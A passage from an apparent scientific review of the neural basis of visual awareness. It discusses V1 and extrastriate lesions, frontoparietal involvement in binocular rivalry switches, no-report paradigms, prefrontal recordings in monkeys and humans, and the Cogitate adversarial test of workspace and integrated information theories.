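Visual experiences that don't begin with the eyes offer another test of whether V1 is necessary for awareness, because V1 isn't needed to pass on their input. In 2012 Holly Bridge and colleagues described SBR, a man who was almost completely blind after damage confined to the grey matter around V1 in both hemispheres. He could still imagine things vividly. When he did, activity in the rest of his visual cortex looked like that of sighted people, whereas pictures shown to him produced only weak responses.

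There is similar evidence from dreams. In the 1990s Mark Solms collected accounts of dreaming from people with brain damage, and found that those with damage to V1 could still see in their dreams. People who had lost the visual part of their dreams tended to have damage in later visual areas. Similarly, V5 was active when ST reported seeing movement while the screen was empty.

Imagining a face differs from seeing one, and researchers rely on patients' reports of both. Patients with damage on one side can also use V1 on the other side when they dream. SBR's case is stronger because both sides were damaged, although he kept a little sight and so perhaps a little of V1. The simplest reading of these cases is that V1 is normally needed to bring signals from the eyes to areas that can produce visual experience without it. The cases don't rule out that V1 adds fine detail to ordinary sight, since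 mental images and dreams may lack it.

### Losing colour, movement or faces

Damage beyond V1 can also cause blindness. Hauw, Sangaré and colleagues (2024) described a patient with damage to both main routes forward from V1 in each hemisphere. Parts of V1 survived and still responded to pictures, but the patient was not aware of the pictures. Hauw and colleagues take this as support for a causal role of the prefrontal cortex, because V1 was no longer connected to it. But the damage had also destroyed much of the later visual cortex, which could explain the blindness just as well. The case does show that activity in the surviving parts of V1 was not enough for sight.

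Smaller injuries cause the selective losses that Crick and Koch had in mind when they wrote about essential nodes. In 1983 Josef Zihl and colleagues described a woman with damage to the region that includes MT on both sides of the brain. She had trouble pouring tea because it looked frozen, and she couldn't safely cross a road because a car that had seemed far away was suddenly close. She could still see colours and recognise objects, and she kept some ability to see slow movement. Her damage extended well beyond MT, but the 1992 TMS experiment produced a similar loss by disrupting a much smaller area.

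Damage to the underside of the occipital lobe, near V4, can take away colour vision, a condition called cerebral achromatopsia. People with it describe the world as grey, or only half of what they see as grey if the damage is on one side. One patient, MS, could not tell apart two colours of equal brightness, but he could still find the border between them. His brain was still using differences in wavelength, but he did not experience them as colour. This resembles blindsight for a single feature, and it means that a wavelength signal somewhere in the visual system is not enough for seeing colour.

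Face blindness, or prosopagnosia, is less clear evidence about awareness. People who acquire it usually have damage to the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes, on the right or on both sides. They can't recognise familiar faces, but most can still see that a face is a face and point out the eyes and mouth, so they haven't lost all experience of faces.

Electrical stimulation can change how a face looks. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two sites on the underside of the right temporal lobe in a man with epilepsy. Recordings and functional MRI had shown that both sites responded mainly to faces. While the current was on, Parvizi's face seemed to the man to become someone else's, but other objects hardly changed. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported that another patient saw parts of a face appear on a box and a ball when they stimulated similar sites. So activity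 in this region can change how a face looks and even make someone see facial features where there are none, but the current may have acted partly through connected areas.

A person who can't see colour is still aware of shapes, and the man whose doctor's face changed could still see the rest of the room. These results suggest that parts of extrastriate cortex are necessary for particular contents, such as colour or movement, but that no single part is necessary for all visual awareness. Losing V1, by contrast, removes almost every kind of content from part of the visual field, but V1, like the retina, may be necessary only as a source of input.

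## Do parietal and frontal cortex cause rivalry switches, or respond to them?

Activity also changes outside visual cortex when one picture gives way to the other. Lumer, Friston and Rees (1998), in *Neural Correlates of Perceptual Rivalry in the Human Brain*, compared BOLD activity during rivalry with activity during a replay. Some extrastriate areas responded to changes in both conditions, but parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, mostly on the right, responded more to the spontaneous switches. Lumer and colleagues linked this extra activity to whatever makes perception change, and concluded that these areas "play a central role in conscious perception" by biasing what a person sees.

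In 1999 Leopold and Logothetis went further and proposed that higher areas periodically force the visual system to reevaluate its interpretation. Later experiments mostly reproduced the extra activity but did not settle whether it causes the switches or responds to them. *Multistable Perception and the Role of the Frontoparietal Cortex in Perceptual Inference* (Brascamp, Sterzer and colleagues, 2018), a review by researchers who had worked on both sides of the dispute, combined ten imaging studies. Activity appeared most consistently in the right inferior frontal cortex, low on the side of the frontal lobe. It also appeared often in the frontal eye field and the intraparietal sulcus, and less often in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further forward. Most of these sites belong to networks that direct attention, and a sudden change in what one sees attracts attention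 whatever caused it.

A region could be active at a switch because it causes the switch or because it responds to it. It could also help combine many local rivalries, each in a small part of the visual field, into one picture.

### Gradual switches and sudden replays

In 2007, Philipp Sterzer and Andreas Kleinschmidt tried to settle the question by timing brain responses. They showed people an ambiguous display that seemed to move in one of two directions. The BOLD response in the right inferior frontal cortex began earlier for spontaneous switches than for replayed ones, and no other region showed this difference. They took this as a sign that the inferior frontal cortex helps cause switches.

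However, their replay switched between displays instantly, whereas many spontaneous switches take time. The response to a spontaneous switch could therefore start earlier relative to the button press simply because the switch started earlier.

Knapen, Brascamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Frontal and Parietal Brain Areas in Bistable Perception*, therefore measured how long each transition lasted by having participants, all men, report when it began and ended, both in rivalry and with ambiguous motion. Longer transitions came with more activity in the right frontal and parietal cortex. The researchers then compared rivalry with two replays of it. When the pictures in the replay changed almost instantly, real switches again came with more activity than replayed ones. The difference disappeared when the replayed transitions lasted as long as participants had reported.

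This explains Lumer and colleagues' result without assuming that the frontal and parietal areas help start a switch. It doesn't rule out that they do, because a large response to the transition could hide a small causal signal. Knapen and colleagues claimed only that at least one component of the activity is a response.

Differences in duration can't explain every result, either. In 2013 Veith Weilnhammer and colleagues used a Lissajous figure, a moving curve that looks like a rotating object and appears to reverse direction abruptly. Spontaneous reversals still produced more frontal and parietal activity than replayed ones, although both were sudden. But replays can differ from spontaneous switches in ways other than duration. Brascamp and colleagues have the impression that trained observers can often tell the two apart.

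### Switches that nobody reports or notices

Stefan Frässle and colleagues removed the report instead. In their 2014 experiment, people viewed large striped patterns during rivalry and replay, sometimes reporting what they saw and sometimes just watching. In one version, the stripes moved in opposite directions in the two eyes. As *The No-Report Paradigm* explains, the eyes slowly follow the motion a person sees and then jump back, so the direction of the slow movement reveals the percept. In another, one pattern was brighter, and the researchers inferred the percept from pupil size.

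When people watched without reporting what they saw, the difference between rivalry and replay shrank in several frontal and parietal regions. In the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, it was no longer statistically significant. The inferior frontal cortex and the frontal eye field still responded more to rivalry switches than to replayed ones. Much, but not all, of the frontal activity in earlier experiments was therefore related to reporting.

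In *Is the Frontal Lobe Involved in Conscious Perception?* (2015), Jan Brascamp and Marnix Naber, one of Frässle's co-authors, argued that the debate had conflated activity that accompanies a switch with activity that reflects the content of a percept. Frässle's experiment concerned switches. A region might play no part in them and still represent what a person is seeing.

People who don't report a switch can still notice it, like Block's bored monkey. Block called for "no-cognition" experiments that would prevent noticing as well, and according to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* he considered one already successful. In that experiment, described in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015) showed each eye a different moving pattern. The patterns looked so alike that participants could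 not tell when one replaced the other, but their judgements at set times allowed the researchers to establish that perception was still switching between the eyes.

With these inconspicuous switches, the frontal and parietal response became negligible. When the two patterns had different colours, so that people could see the switches, the response appeared even without a key press. In 2016 Zou and colleagues used coloured stripes that flickered too fast for people to see them. The invisible stripes alternated much as visible ones do, yet showing them produced no detectable activity in frontal or parietal areas.

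Competition between the eyes can therefore occur without a measurable frontal or parietal response. The implications for awareness are less clear. If two patterns look the same, a switch between them changes which eye's signals prevail but may hardly change the viewer's experience. Someone who thinks awareness depends on the prefrontal cortex would then expect little activity there. The method also can't be applied to ambiguous drawings, because their two interpretations have to look different. Brascamp and colleagues allow that a wider set of areas may help to resolve a conflict when the alternatives look different and the difference matters to what a person is doing.

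### Disrupting parietal cortex

Disrupting frontal or parietal areas with TMS has changed the rate of switching in several experiments, increasing it in some and decreasing it in others. This should not happen if these areas only respond to switches. Groups led by David Carmel, Ryota Kanai and Natalia Zaretskaya stimulated two sites along the intraparietal sulcus, less than three centimetres apart.

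| Experiment | Parietal site | Timing of TMS | Display | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmel, 2010 | Anterior, right | Before viewing | Rivalry | Faster |
| Kanai, 2011 | Anterior, right | Before viewing | Rotating sphere | Faster |
| Zaretskaya, 2010 | Anterior, both sides | During viewing | Rivalry | Slower |
| Kanai, 2010 | Posterior, both sides | Before viewing | Rotating sphere | Slower |

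Carmel's and Kanai's first results conflicted, but the two studies had used different displays as well as different sites. Kanai's 2011 paper, *Structural and functional fractionation of right superior parietal cortex in bistable perception*, addressed the conflict by testing the anterior site with the rotating sphere. Switching sped up, as it had in rivalry, which suggests that the site made the difference. Consistent with this, people with more grey matter at the anterior site tended to have longer percepts, while people with more at the posterior site tended to have shorter ones. *Brain activity dynamics in human parietal regions during spontaneous switches* (Megumi, Bahrami and colleagues, 2015) describes a proposal that the two areas form a hierarchy and that their interactions determine when perception switches.

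That account does not explain why stimulating the anterior site slowed rivalry in Zaretskaya's study. She gave the pulses while people were watching, which can affect tissue differently from stimulation given beforehand to reduce its excitability. A 2016 replication supported a role for the anterior site but not for the posterior one. *Parietal theta burst TMS does not modulate bistable perception* later reported no effect from theta-burst stimulation, which uses rapid bursts of pulses to change excitability for some time afterwards. The parietal cortex probably affects how often perception switches, but researchers can't yet predict whether a given type of stimulation will make switches more or less frequent.

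A region can affect the rate of switching without starting the switches. In the rivalry model with two populations that inhibit each other and tire, lowering the inhibition β from 1.5 to 1.4 shortens the settled phases from 0.94τ to 0.74τ, or from 1.9 to 1.5 seconds if τ is 2 seconds. If parietal cortex only helped set the level of inhibition in visual cortex, a small disturbance to its output could therefore speed up switching by about a quarter, even though every switch still began in visual cortex. A disturbance that raised the inhibition would slow switching down. TMS over the occipital cortex can also prompt a switch, so the parietal lobe isn't the only place where stimulation affects rivalry.

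### Disrupting frontal cortex

*On the functional relevance of frontal cortex* (2011) reports the first good test of frontal cortex's role in switching. People watched an ambiguous rotating object while receiving TMS over frontal, parietal and visual areas. Stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex impaired their ability to control the switches deliberately, but did not affect switching when they watched passively.

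The site in that experiment lay outside the frontal areas that respond most reliably at switches. In *An active role of inferior frontal cortex in conscious experience*, Weilnhammer, Fritsch and colleagues (2021) used computational modelling and functional MRI to infer a loop in which V5 detects conflict between the visual signals and the current percept and signals it to the inferior frontal cortex, which sends back feedback that helps to resolve it. If this is right, disrupting the frontal part of the loop should make percepts last longer, and theta-burst TMS over the inferior frontal cortex had that effect.

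This is better evidence for a causal role than any difference between rivalry and replay, because the activity that TMS disrupted can't have been merely a consequence of seeing a switch. On this evidence, though, the frontal cortex influences a competition that takes place elsewhere, since people still saw the display and their perception kept switching, only more slowly.

A second 2021 experiment, *Causal roles of prefrontal cortex during spontaneous perceptual switching*, may explain why others had missed such effects. It tracked each person's brain activity as it moved between recurring patterns and triggered the TMS when a particular pattern occurred. Stimulating the frontal eye field, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or the inferior frontal cortex then changed how perception alternated. These changes were detectable only with this timing, so the effects of pulses given regardless of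 brain state might cancel out. But Weilnhammer and colleagues changed switching without such timing, so the two results conflict on when frontal stimulation works.

### From local contests to one picture

V1 neurons that prefer the left eye and those that prefer the right lie in narrow alternating bands. If neighbouring bands compete separately in each part of the visual field, something has to coordinate the results, or people would see patchworks of the two eyes' images most of the time. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mesoscale cortical mechanisms of perceptual conflict resolution in binocular rivalry*, used a 7-tesla scanner, strong enough to resolve the bands and the depth of activity within the cortex. They attribute the local competition to inhibition between bands in V1, and its coordination to feedback from the intraparietal sulcus.

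*Hierarchical and fine-scale mechanisms of binocular rivalry for conscious perception* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports the measurements and explains why the depth in V1 at which rivalry has most effect gives a clue to where the competition comes from. Signals from the thalamus arrive mainly in the middle layers, connections between neighbouring bands are most prominent in the upper layers, and feedback from later areas reaches the upper and deep layers.

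Twelve people watched red and green stripes compete, then watched a replay. The bands for each eye became more active when the person saw that eye's image. These changes were about 40 per cent as large in rivalry as in replay. In replay, they were largest in the middle layers, as expected when the input changes. Relative to replay, the changes in rivalry were largest in the upper layers and smallest in the deep ones. Feedback alone should have affected the deep layers more than the middle ones, so the result favours inhibition between bands. In a separate experiment with 15 people, activity in the parts of the thalamic relay that respond more to one eye did not follow the switches. This conflicts with Yildirim and Schneider's finding in three people, and suggests that the relay does not determine which image a person sees.

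To look for coordination among the bands, Qian and colleagues compared V1's moment-to-moment activity with a map of the bands. The activity matches the map closely when all the bands favour the same eye, and poorly when patches favour different eyes. Relative to replay, coordination during rivalry was stronger in the upper and deep layers than in the middle ones, which fits a contribution from feedback.

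For the parietal evidence, Qian and colleagues trained a decoder to tell which eye was viewing a flickering checkerboard, then applied it to activity in the intraparietal sulcus. The decoder could identify which eye's image the person was seeing during rivalry but not during replay, even though the images really did move from one eye to the other in replay. People generally don't know which eye an image comes from, so reporting what they saw is unlikely to explain this signal. Modelling how the areas influence one another also suggested that feedback from parietal cortex to V2, and from V2 to V1, was stronger during rivalry. But the model included only those three areas, so it couldn't have revealed a source elsewhere.

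In a conference presentation, *Recurrent processes synchronize local competitions into coherent perception in binocular rivalry*, Yan, Qian and Zhang (2026) tested the idea with behaviour. How well separate patches switched together depended on awareness and attention, but not on how far apart the patches' representations lay in the cortex. That distance should have mattered if coordination came only from activity spreading between neighbours. In their computer model, local contests continued without the higher level, but the patches switched together only when it was active.

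The same model gives a reason to be cautious about evidence from timing. The higher level usually switched before the lower level, yet making the lower units switch together strongly influenced what the higher level did next. Because each level affected the other, the one that changed first had not necessarily started the process.

### Rhythms before a switch

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and can follow activity over fractions of a second. In *Alpha oscillations mediate inhibitory control and perceptual transitions during binocular rivalry*, Mokri, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2025) used MEG to measure alpha rhythms in 28 people. These are waves of activity that repeat 8 to 13 times a second, and many researchers associate them with inhibition in visual areas.

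Alpha activity in V1 began to fall about 780 milliseconds before people reported that a new picture had taken over, compared with about 430 milliseconds in replay. Before people reported a mixture of the two pictures, alpha rose instead. Mokri and colleagues suggest that weaker inhibition destabilises the current percept and allows the other picture to be seen. They also found that, before a new picture became dominant, alpha activity in parietal areas predicted later activity in early visual areas. The main direction of influence reversed afterwards.

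But the images in their replay changed instantly, a weakness Knapen and colleagues had identified in 2011, while in rivalry people saw mixtures for an average of 0.85 seconds at a time. The earlier fall in alpha may therefore have begun when the new picture was already coming into view. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because one area's activity can predict another's if both receive signals from a third.

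In September 2026 Li and colleagues, in *Sequential alpha and theta dynamics resolve competition between rival visual stimuli*, reported that parietal alpha activity was followed by frontal theta activity (3 to 7 waves a second) during rivalry. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people viewed a target in rivalry with a distractor. Each image flickered at its own rate, which gave it a separate signal in the recording. The alpha activity accompanied a clearer separation between the two images, though neither signal became stronger. This effect was greatest when perception was most uncertain. The theta activity accompanied suppression of the distractor.

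eLife's assessment called the findings valuable but the evidence incomplete, because of the design and limits of the method. The participants also had a reason to favour one image, which people in ordinary rivalry usually lack. The frontal rhythm might therefore reflect the effort to ignore something. Similarly, in 2011, disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affected only deliberate control of switching.

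Recordings from single neurons place frontal activity earlier in the sequence. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* found medial frontal activity about two seconds before people reported a rivalry switch, but no equally early activity when the picture itself changed. Preparing to press a button can't explain that difference, because people reported both kinds of change. But in rivalry a viewer may notice the current picture starting to weaken, whereas the external changes came without warning.

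So frontal cortex may well influence when a switch happens, and parietal cortex may help the whole picture change together. Neither role would make these areas the basis of the experience. A burst of activity at each switch can't sustain the sight of the face for the couple of seconds until the next one. The parietal signal that Qian and colleagues decoded did last, but it differed between the two eyes, and viewers couldn't tell which eye they were seeing with. It was also missing during replay, when they saw much the same thing.

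## Does prefrontal cortex carry what is seen when no report is asked for?

If the prefrontal cortex is part of the basis of seeing, its activity should depend on what the person sees, not just change when the percept switches. This should be true even when nobody asks for a report, because people see many things they never mention.

In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, Block (2019) notes that both sides of the debate accept that parts of the parietal cortex are involved in awareness, but disagree about whether certain regions in front of the central sulcus are necessary for it. Block thinks this dispute about location is a proxy for a deeper one about whether conscious seeing requires cognition, such as judging, deciding or remembering. The prefrontal cortex matters so much to both sides because some cognition seems to need it.

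### What each theory predicts

Global neuronal workspace theory makes the most specific prediction about timing. When a face appears, a brief burst of prefrontal activity specific to the face should follow within about half a second. The activity then dies away, and the brain stores the information in a form that doesn't require continued firing. Another burst should follow when the face disappears and the person begins to see a blank screen. On this account, the person sees the face continuously, although the prefrontal cortex is active only at the beginning and the end.

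Higher-order theorists disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex represents what a person sees. Some think it does, in which case a good enough decoder should be able to read "a face turned to the left" from it. Others think the content stays in visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex holds only a pointer, which picks out one sensory representation and may also indicate how reliable it is. A pointer need not resemble what it points to, so a failure to decode the face from the prefrontal cortex would be a problem only for the first view.

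Recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory both predict that posterior cortex is enough for awareness. Integrated information theory also predicts that posterior activity specific to the face will last as long as the person sees it, and that adding prefrontal signals will not improve a decoder. Neither theory rules out prefrontal activity, since a person who sees a face may go on to think about it. Finding that prefrontal cortex carries the percept would therefore remove an objection to the prefrontal theories, but it would not refute these two.

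### Monkeys that only had to look

In 2012 Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues reported recordings from the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, during flash suppression. *Parallel and functionally segregated processing of task phase and conscious content* (Kapoor, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. Three monkeys kept their eyes on a spot while one eye was shown a face or a checkerboard for a second. Then the other picture appeared in the other eye. On some trials the first picture vanished as the second appeared, and on others it stayed but the new picture suppressed it. The monkeys saw the same sequence either way, so a neuron that responds only to what is seen should respond the same way on both kinds of trial. The monkeys received a drink for keeping their gaze steady and never had to indicate what they saw.

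Of 1,285 neurons, 151 preferred one of the pictures. Between 60 and 90 per cent of these followed the percept, depending on how selective a neuron had to be to count. Hesse and Tsao found similar shares in inferotemporal cortex.

The activity of most of the other neurons was unrelated to the pictures. Kapoor and colleagues set aside a few that hardly fired and sorted the remaining 1,083 by when they were most active. Some fired near the start of the trial, some after one of the pictures appeared, some around the time the picture was due to change, and some near the end. About 90 per cent fired at about the same rate whether or not a suppressed picture was present. So the prefrontal cortex keeps track of a task even when no report is required. But the way the cells' firing varied together from trial to trial suggests that these neurons formed a separate group from those that followed the percept.

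In flash suppression, every change in what is seen coincides with a new picture appearing, so prefrontal activity might only reflect visual cortex's response to that picture. Rivalry avoids this problem because the percept changes while the pictures stay the same. In a 2022 study, Vishal Kapoor and colleagues showed monkeys patterns that moved in opposite directions in the two eyes, and inferred which direction each monkey saw from the slow following movements of its eyes. Electrode arrays recorded many prefrontal neurons at once. Neurons that preferred one direction fired more when the monkey saw that direction, and the researchers could decode the percept from the neurons' combined activity. In control tests, they could still decode a pattern's direction when the monkeys held their eyes still, which suggests that the signal did not come only from eye movements.

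A related 2023 study led by Abhilash Dwarakanath examined slower voltage changes in the same region. Bursts of slow waves, between one and nine a second, became more common just before the percept switched by itself. When the experimenters changed the picture instead, the bursts came afterwards. The bursts interrupted a faster rhythm, of about 20 to 40 waves a second, that was linked to the neurons favouring the direction currently seen. The researchers proposed that the faster rhythm helps to keep a percept stable, while the slow bursts let the competing percept replace it.

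This order of events does not show that the prefrontal cortex starts the switch, because the old percept may already have been weakening before the eyes began to follow the new direction. In their letter *Prefrontal Cortex and Consciousness*, Panagiotaropoulos, Dwarakanath and Kapoor (2020) accept that the prefrontal cortex most likely does not cause the switches alone. They also separate the activity before a switch from the neurons that signal the percept, so doubts about that activity do not undermine the evidence from those neurons.

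### Block's bored monkey

Block objects that a monkey may still think about what it sees even when it makes no report. The animals spend hours watching patterns drift one way and then the other, with nothing else to do. A person in that position might well think "up" when the pattern seemed to move up and "down" when it seemed to move down. A decoder applied to the prefrontal cortex could be picking up such thoughts. Ordinary daydreaming would not have this effect, but any judgement about the pattern that changes whenever the percept does would be enough.

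Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues find this implausible. To produce their results, the monkeys would have to have the same thought each time they saw a given direction, although nobody had taught them to connect the directions with different actions. The researchers see no reason why boredom would make the monkeys' thoughts so consistent.

Their reply works well against explanations based on elaborate thoughts, but a monkey might recognise upward motion quickly and automatically each time it sees it. Such recognition would be consistent across trials and need no training. The theories disagree about roughly this question, whether such recognition is part of seeing or a consequence of it. Kapoor and colleagues found separate neurons for the percept and for the stage of the task, but this doesn't show that signals for the percept differ from signals for a judgement about it.

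Block proposes to solve this by making the switches impossible to notice. Brascamp, Blake and Knapen did so in a 2015 experiment with moving dots, and the prefrontal response became negligible. All the dots changed direction every 300 milliseconds, so people could not pick out the switches among the other changes or have a different thought for each eye's pattern.

Block argues that these people's experience did change at a switch. At any moment the dots in the two eyes were moving differently, and when Brascamp and colleagues gave the eyes different numbers of dots, people tended to report a density that matched one eye rather than a blend of both. Block concludes that they were seeing one pattern at a time. He thinks they could have reported the dots they saw after any switch, but did not know which of the many changes were switches.

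Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues argue that a switch the viewer cannot report is not a switch in conscious perception, so they would not expect the prefrontal cortex to respond to it. They point out that activity in V1 alternates in a similar way even in anaesthetised monkeys. Block distinguishes having an experience from having access to it for reasoning and report, while his critics treat the ability to report as a mark of consciousness. The two sides therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same scan, and a better scanner would not resolve their disagreement.

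They also disagree about what to infer when prefrontal neurons respond similarly to rivalry and to real changes in the picture. Block, as Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues describe his view, infers that the region has no part in the competition, since the neurons for the two pictures should inhibit each other during rivalry. Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues reply that the inhibition could happen in earlier areas and the prefrontal cortex could reflect the result. This is a reasonable defence of a prefrontal role in awareness, but on this account the competition itself takes place elsewhere.

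### What a scanner can miss

The monkey recordings and the human scans may disagree because the recordings measure individual cells, while the scans pool many cells together. As an invented example, suppose a patch of prefrontal cortex has 100 cells. When a monkey sees upward motion, 50 of them fire 15 times a second and the other 50 fire 10 times a second. When it sees downward motion, the two groups swap rates. The average is (50 × 15 + 50 × 10) / 100 = 12.5 times a second in both cases, so a measurement that pools all the cells shows no difference.

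A decoder that receives the two groups separately can subtract one total from the other. Over one second, the difference is 750 − 500 = 250 impulses for upward motion and −250 for downward motion. If each cell varies randomly and independently, with a variance equal to its mean, the standard deviation of the difference is √(750 + 500), or about 35, so the decoder would almost never be wrong. With only a tenth of a second of firing, it would still be right about 99 per cent of the time. Real neurons share some of their random variation, which can make decoding harder. The average across both groups would still be uninformative.

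A decoder can get more from functional MRI than a single average by comparing many small blocks of tissue, but only if the groups are unevenly mixed within those blocks. In a block where 55 per cent of the cells belong to one group, the average would move between 12.75 and 12.25, a change of 4 per cent. In a block with equal numbers, it would not move. Many face neurons in inferotemporal cortex lie together in patches large enough for a scanner to detect. If prefrontal neurons with different preferences are more thoroughly mixed, scans will make the content of experience appear to be carried farther back in the cortex than it is.

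Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau argued in 2017 that a few null findings do not refute the prefrontal theories. According to Block, they cited recordings from electrodes on the surface of the human brain, which showed prefrontal differences even when people did not have to report a stimulus. Block replies that those patients could still have been thinking about what they saw. But he grants that, in the experiment he favours, the difference between two sets of moving dots may be too subtle for functional MRI to detect, and that recordings from inside the skull could still support the prefrontal theories.

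Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, likewise conclude that null results in frontal cortex alone do not rule out prefrontal theories. But poor sensitivity can't explain every failure to find a signal. A null result is stronger evidence if the same method finds the expected pattern elsewhere in the brain in the same people.

### Electrodes in the human prefrontal cortex

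In people with epilepsy, implanted electrodes often show more prefrontal activity for stimuli that the patient reports seeing than for those the patient misses. Stockart and colleagues describe two experiments designed to separate this activity from the patient's answer. Patients looked at faint stripes and could not prepare an answer until 650 milliseconds later. In one experiment, with six patients, the prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to stripes the patients saw, whatever the contrast. In the other, with nine patients, the start times of responses in the lateral prefrontal cortex fell into two clusters. The researchers suggested that the earlier cluster reflects seeing and the later one what follows.

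The delay prevented the patients from planning a particular movement, but they could still decide whether they had seen anything, and that decision could begin as early as the experience. Stockart and colleagues therefore advise caution about the earlier cluster.

In their own experiment, Stockart and colleagues showed faint faces to 29 patients and trained a decoder on trials where the patients pressed a button as soon as they saw a face. The decoder also worked in every region the researchers examined when the patients had to wait before responding. In a third version, the patients only watched and gave no report. The faces appeared at two intensities, and the researchers assumed that people would see the stronger ones more often. The decoder distinguished the two intensities in the visual cortex on the underside of the brain, but not in frontal or parietal cortex.

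This result fits the idea that the prefrontal signal depends on reporting, but Stockart and colleagues do not conclude from it that the region plays no part in awareness. Each electrode pooled the activity of very many neurons, and patients with no task may have paid less attention and seen fewer faces. The positive result in visual cortex is also inconclusive, because a stronger image can produce a stronger response there even if the patient doesn't see it.

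In another experiment without an immediate report, nine patients watched a ring whose contrast changed several times. At one point its contrast was the same in every trial, but patients could see it if a fainter ring had come before it and couldn't if a stronger one had. Unexpectedly, high-frequency activity, which usually increases with the firing of nearby neurons, rose when the ring was invisible and fell when it was visible, including at sites in the frontal lobe. The patients knew that they would soon have to say whether the ring had disappeared, so its absence may have been the more important event for them. Frontal activity may therefore follow what matters for a task, even when a person sees less. The earlier rings also differed in contrast, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of awareness.

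The difference between the front and back of the cortex is more consistent when pictures are clearly visible. In recordings from 43 patients, the visual cortex gave large responses that varied with the kind of picture. Frontal and parietal cortex responded later, and their responses did not vary with the kind of picture. In another group of ten patients, a decoder could identify the content from activity in occipital and temporal cortex for as long as the picture was present, but from activity in frontal and parietal cortex only briefly after it appeared.

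### A test that both sides agreed on

The Cogitate Consortium made the largest attempt to settle this question. It brought together supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, supporters of integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. They agreed on the experiment, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing before seeing any results, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people, of whom 120 had functional MRI, 102 had MEG, and 34 were patients with electrodes in the brain.

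Participants saw one clear picture at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a "false letter", a meaningless shape resembling a letter. There were 20 examples of each kind, shown from the front or turned to the left or right. In each block people watched for two particular pictures, either a face and an object or a letter and a false letter, so the other two kinds of picture were irrelevant. The direction a picture faced never mattered to the task. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people were aware of the irrelevant pictures too.

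The researchers checked whether a region carried a picture's category regardless of the task by training a decoder on blocks where faces and objects were irrelevant and testing it on blocks where they were relevant, and vice versa. To check whether a region carried a picture's identity, they compared how similar its activity was across repeated showings of the same picture and across different pictures.

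| Content | Posterior cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Category: face or object (guessing: 50%) | Electrodes: over 95%, for about as long as the picture lasted. Functional MRI: about 75% | Electrodes: about 70%, but only briefly. Functional MRI: about 60%, in limited areas |
| Orientation of a face: left, right or front (guessing: 33%) | Electrodes: about 95%. MEG: about 75%. Functional MRI: about 45% | Electrodes and functional MRI: none found. MEG: 35%, possibly leaked from posterior cortex |
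| Identity: which example (electrodes) | Found for objects, letters and false letters, but not for faces | None found |

So the prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, even when it was irrelevant to their task. But the prefrontal electrodes detected no signal for which way a face was turned, although people looking at a face can see this. A statistical comparison favoured the absence of a signal by a factor of between five and nine.

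The category of a stimulus was not entirely irrelevant to the task, since a person looking for a certain letter still has to notice that a face is not a letter. Ferrante and colleagues concede that they can't exclude some involvement of the task. Category was the one kind of content they found reliably in the prefrontal cortex, and it may have been there because it was useful for the task. The electrodes also failed to reveal the identity of faces in posterior cortex, where nearly everyone expects to find it, so the failure to find it in the prefrontal cortex is very weak evidence that it is absent there. The results for objects are more informative, because the same method found their identity in posterior cortex.

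Integrated information theory had predicted that adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones would not improve decoding, and it did not. This result is also consistent with workspace theory. If the prefrontal cortex broadcasts information that visual areas already have, adding its signals should not improve decoding.

### The responses that did not come

Workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, because people then began to see a blank screen. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted responses both then and when it disappeared. A less restricted search found one that responded at both times, though earlier than predicted. The same analysis found the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so poor sensitivity can't easily explain the null result in prefrontal cortex, at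 least for activity large enough to reach these electrodes.

Integrated information theory did better on duration. Activity at 25 of 657 posterior electrodes lasted as long as the picture, and at 13 of these it also differed between categories, mostly because of responses to faces. That met the agreed criterion, but only 8 of 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active for as long as the face was shown, while most responded only when it appeared. Information about a face's orientation also faded after half a second, although the face stayed on the screen unchanged for up to 1.5 seconds.

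The theory's prediction about synchrony failed. Its supporters expected fast rhythms in the areas that recognise a face and the areas that represent its edges to stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the face, because under the theory these areas together form the basis of the experience. But category-selective areas and the earliest visual areas, V1 and V2, were synchronised only briefly and at lower frequencies. Most of this synchrony could be because both areas responded when the picture appeared. With a second measure, which compared changes in signal strength, the researchers found some shared fast activity for objects, but this was also brief.

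Only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, where coverage mattered most for testing this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG and functional MRI did cover V1 and V2, but MEG blurs nearby sources together, and functional MRI is too slow to measure the rhythms.

Workspace theory predicted that category-selective areas and the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronise 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared. The measure the researchers had agreed on in advance showed no such synchrony. The second measure, which they added later, did show a link within the predicted window, for both faces and objects.

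### How the two sides read the results

Supporters of the workspace emphasise what happened when the pictures appeared. In their reply, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, they list as confirmed a brief prefrontal response to visible pictures, whatever the pictures' duration or relevance, along with the decoding in inferior frontal cortex and the synchrony between frontal and visual areas. They give the expected time of the response as 200 to 800 milliseconds, a wider window than the one the consortium had agreed on.

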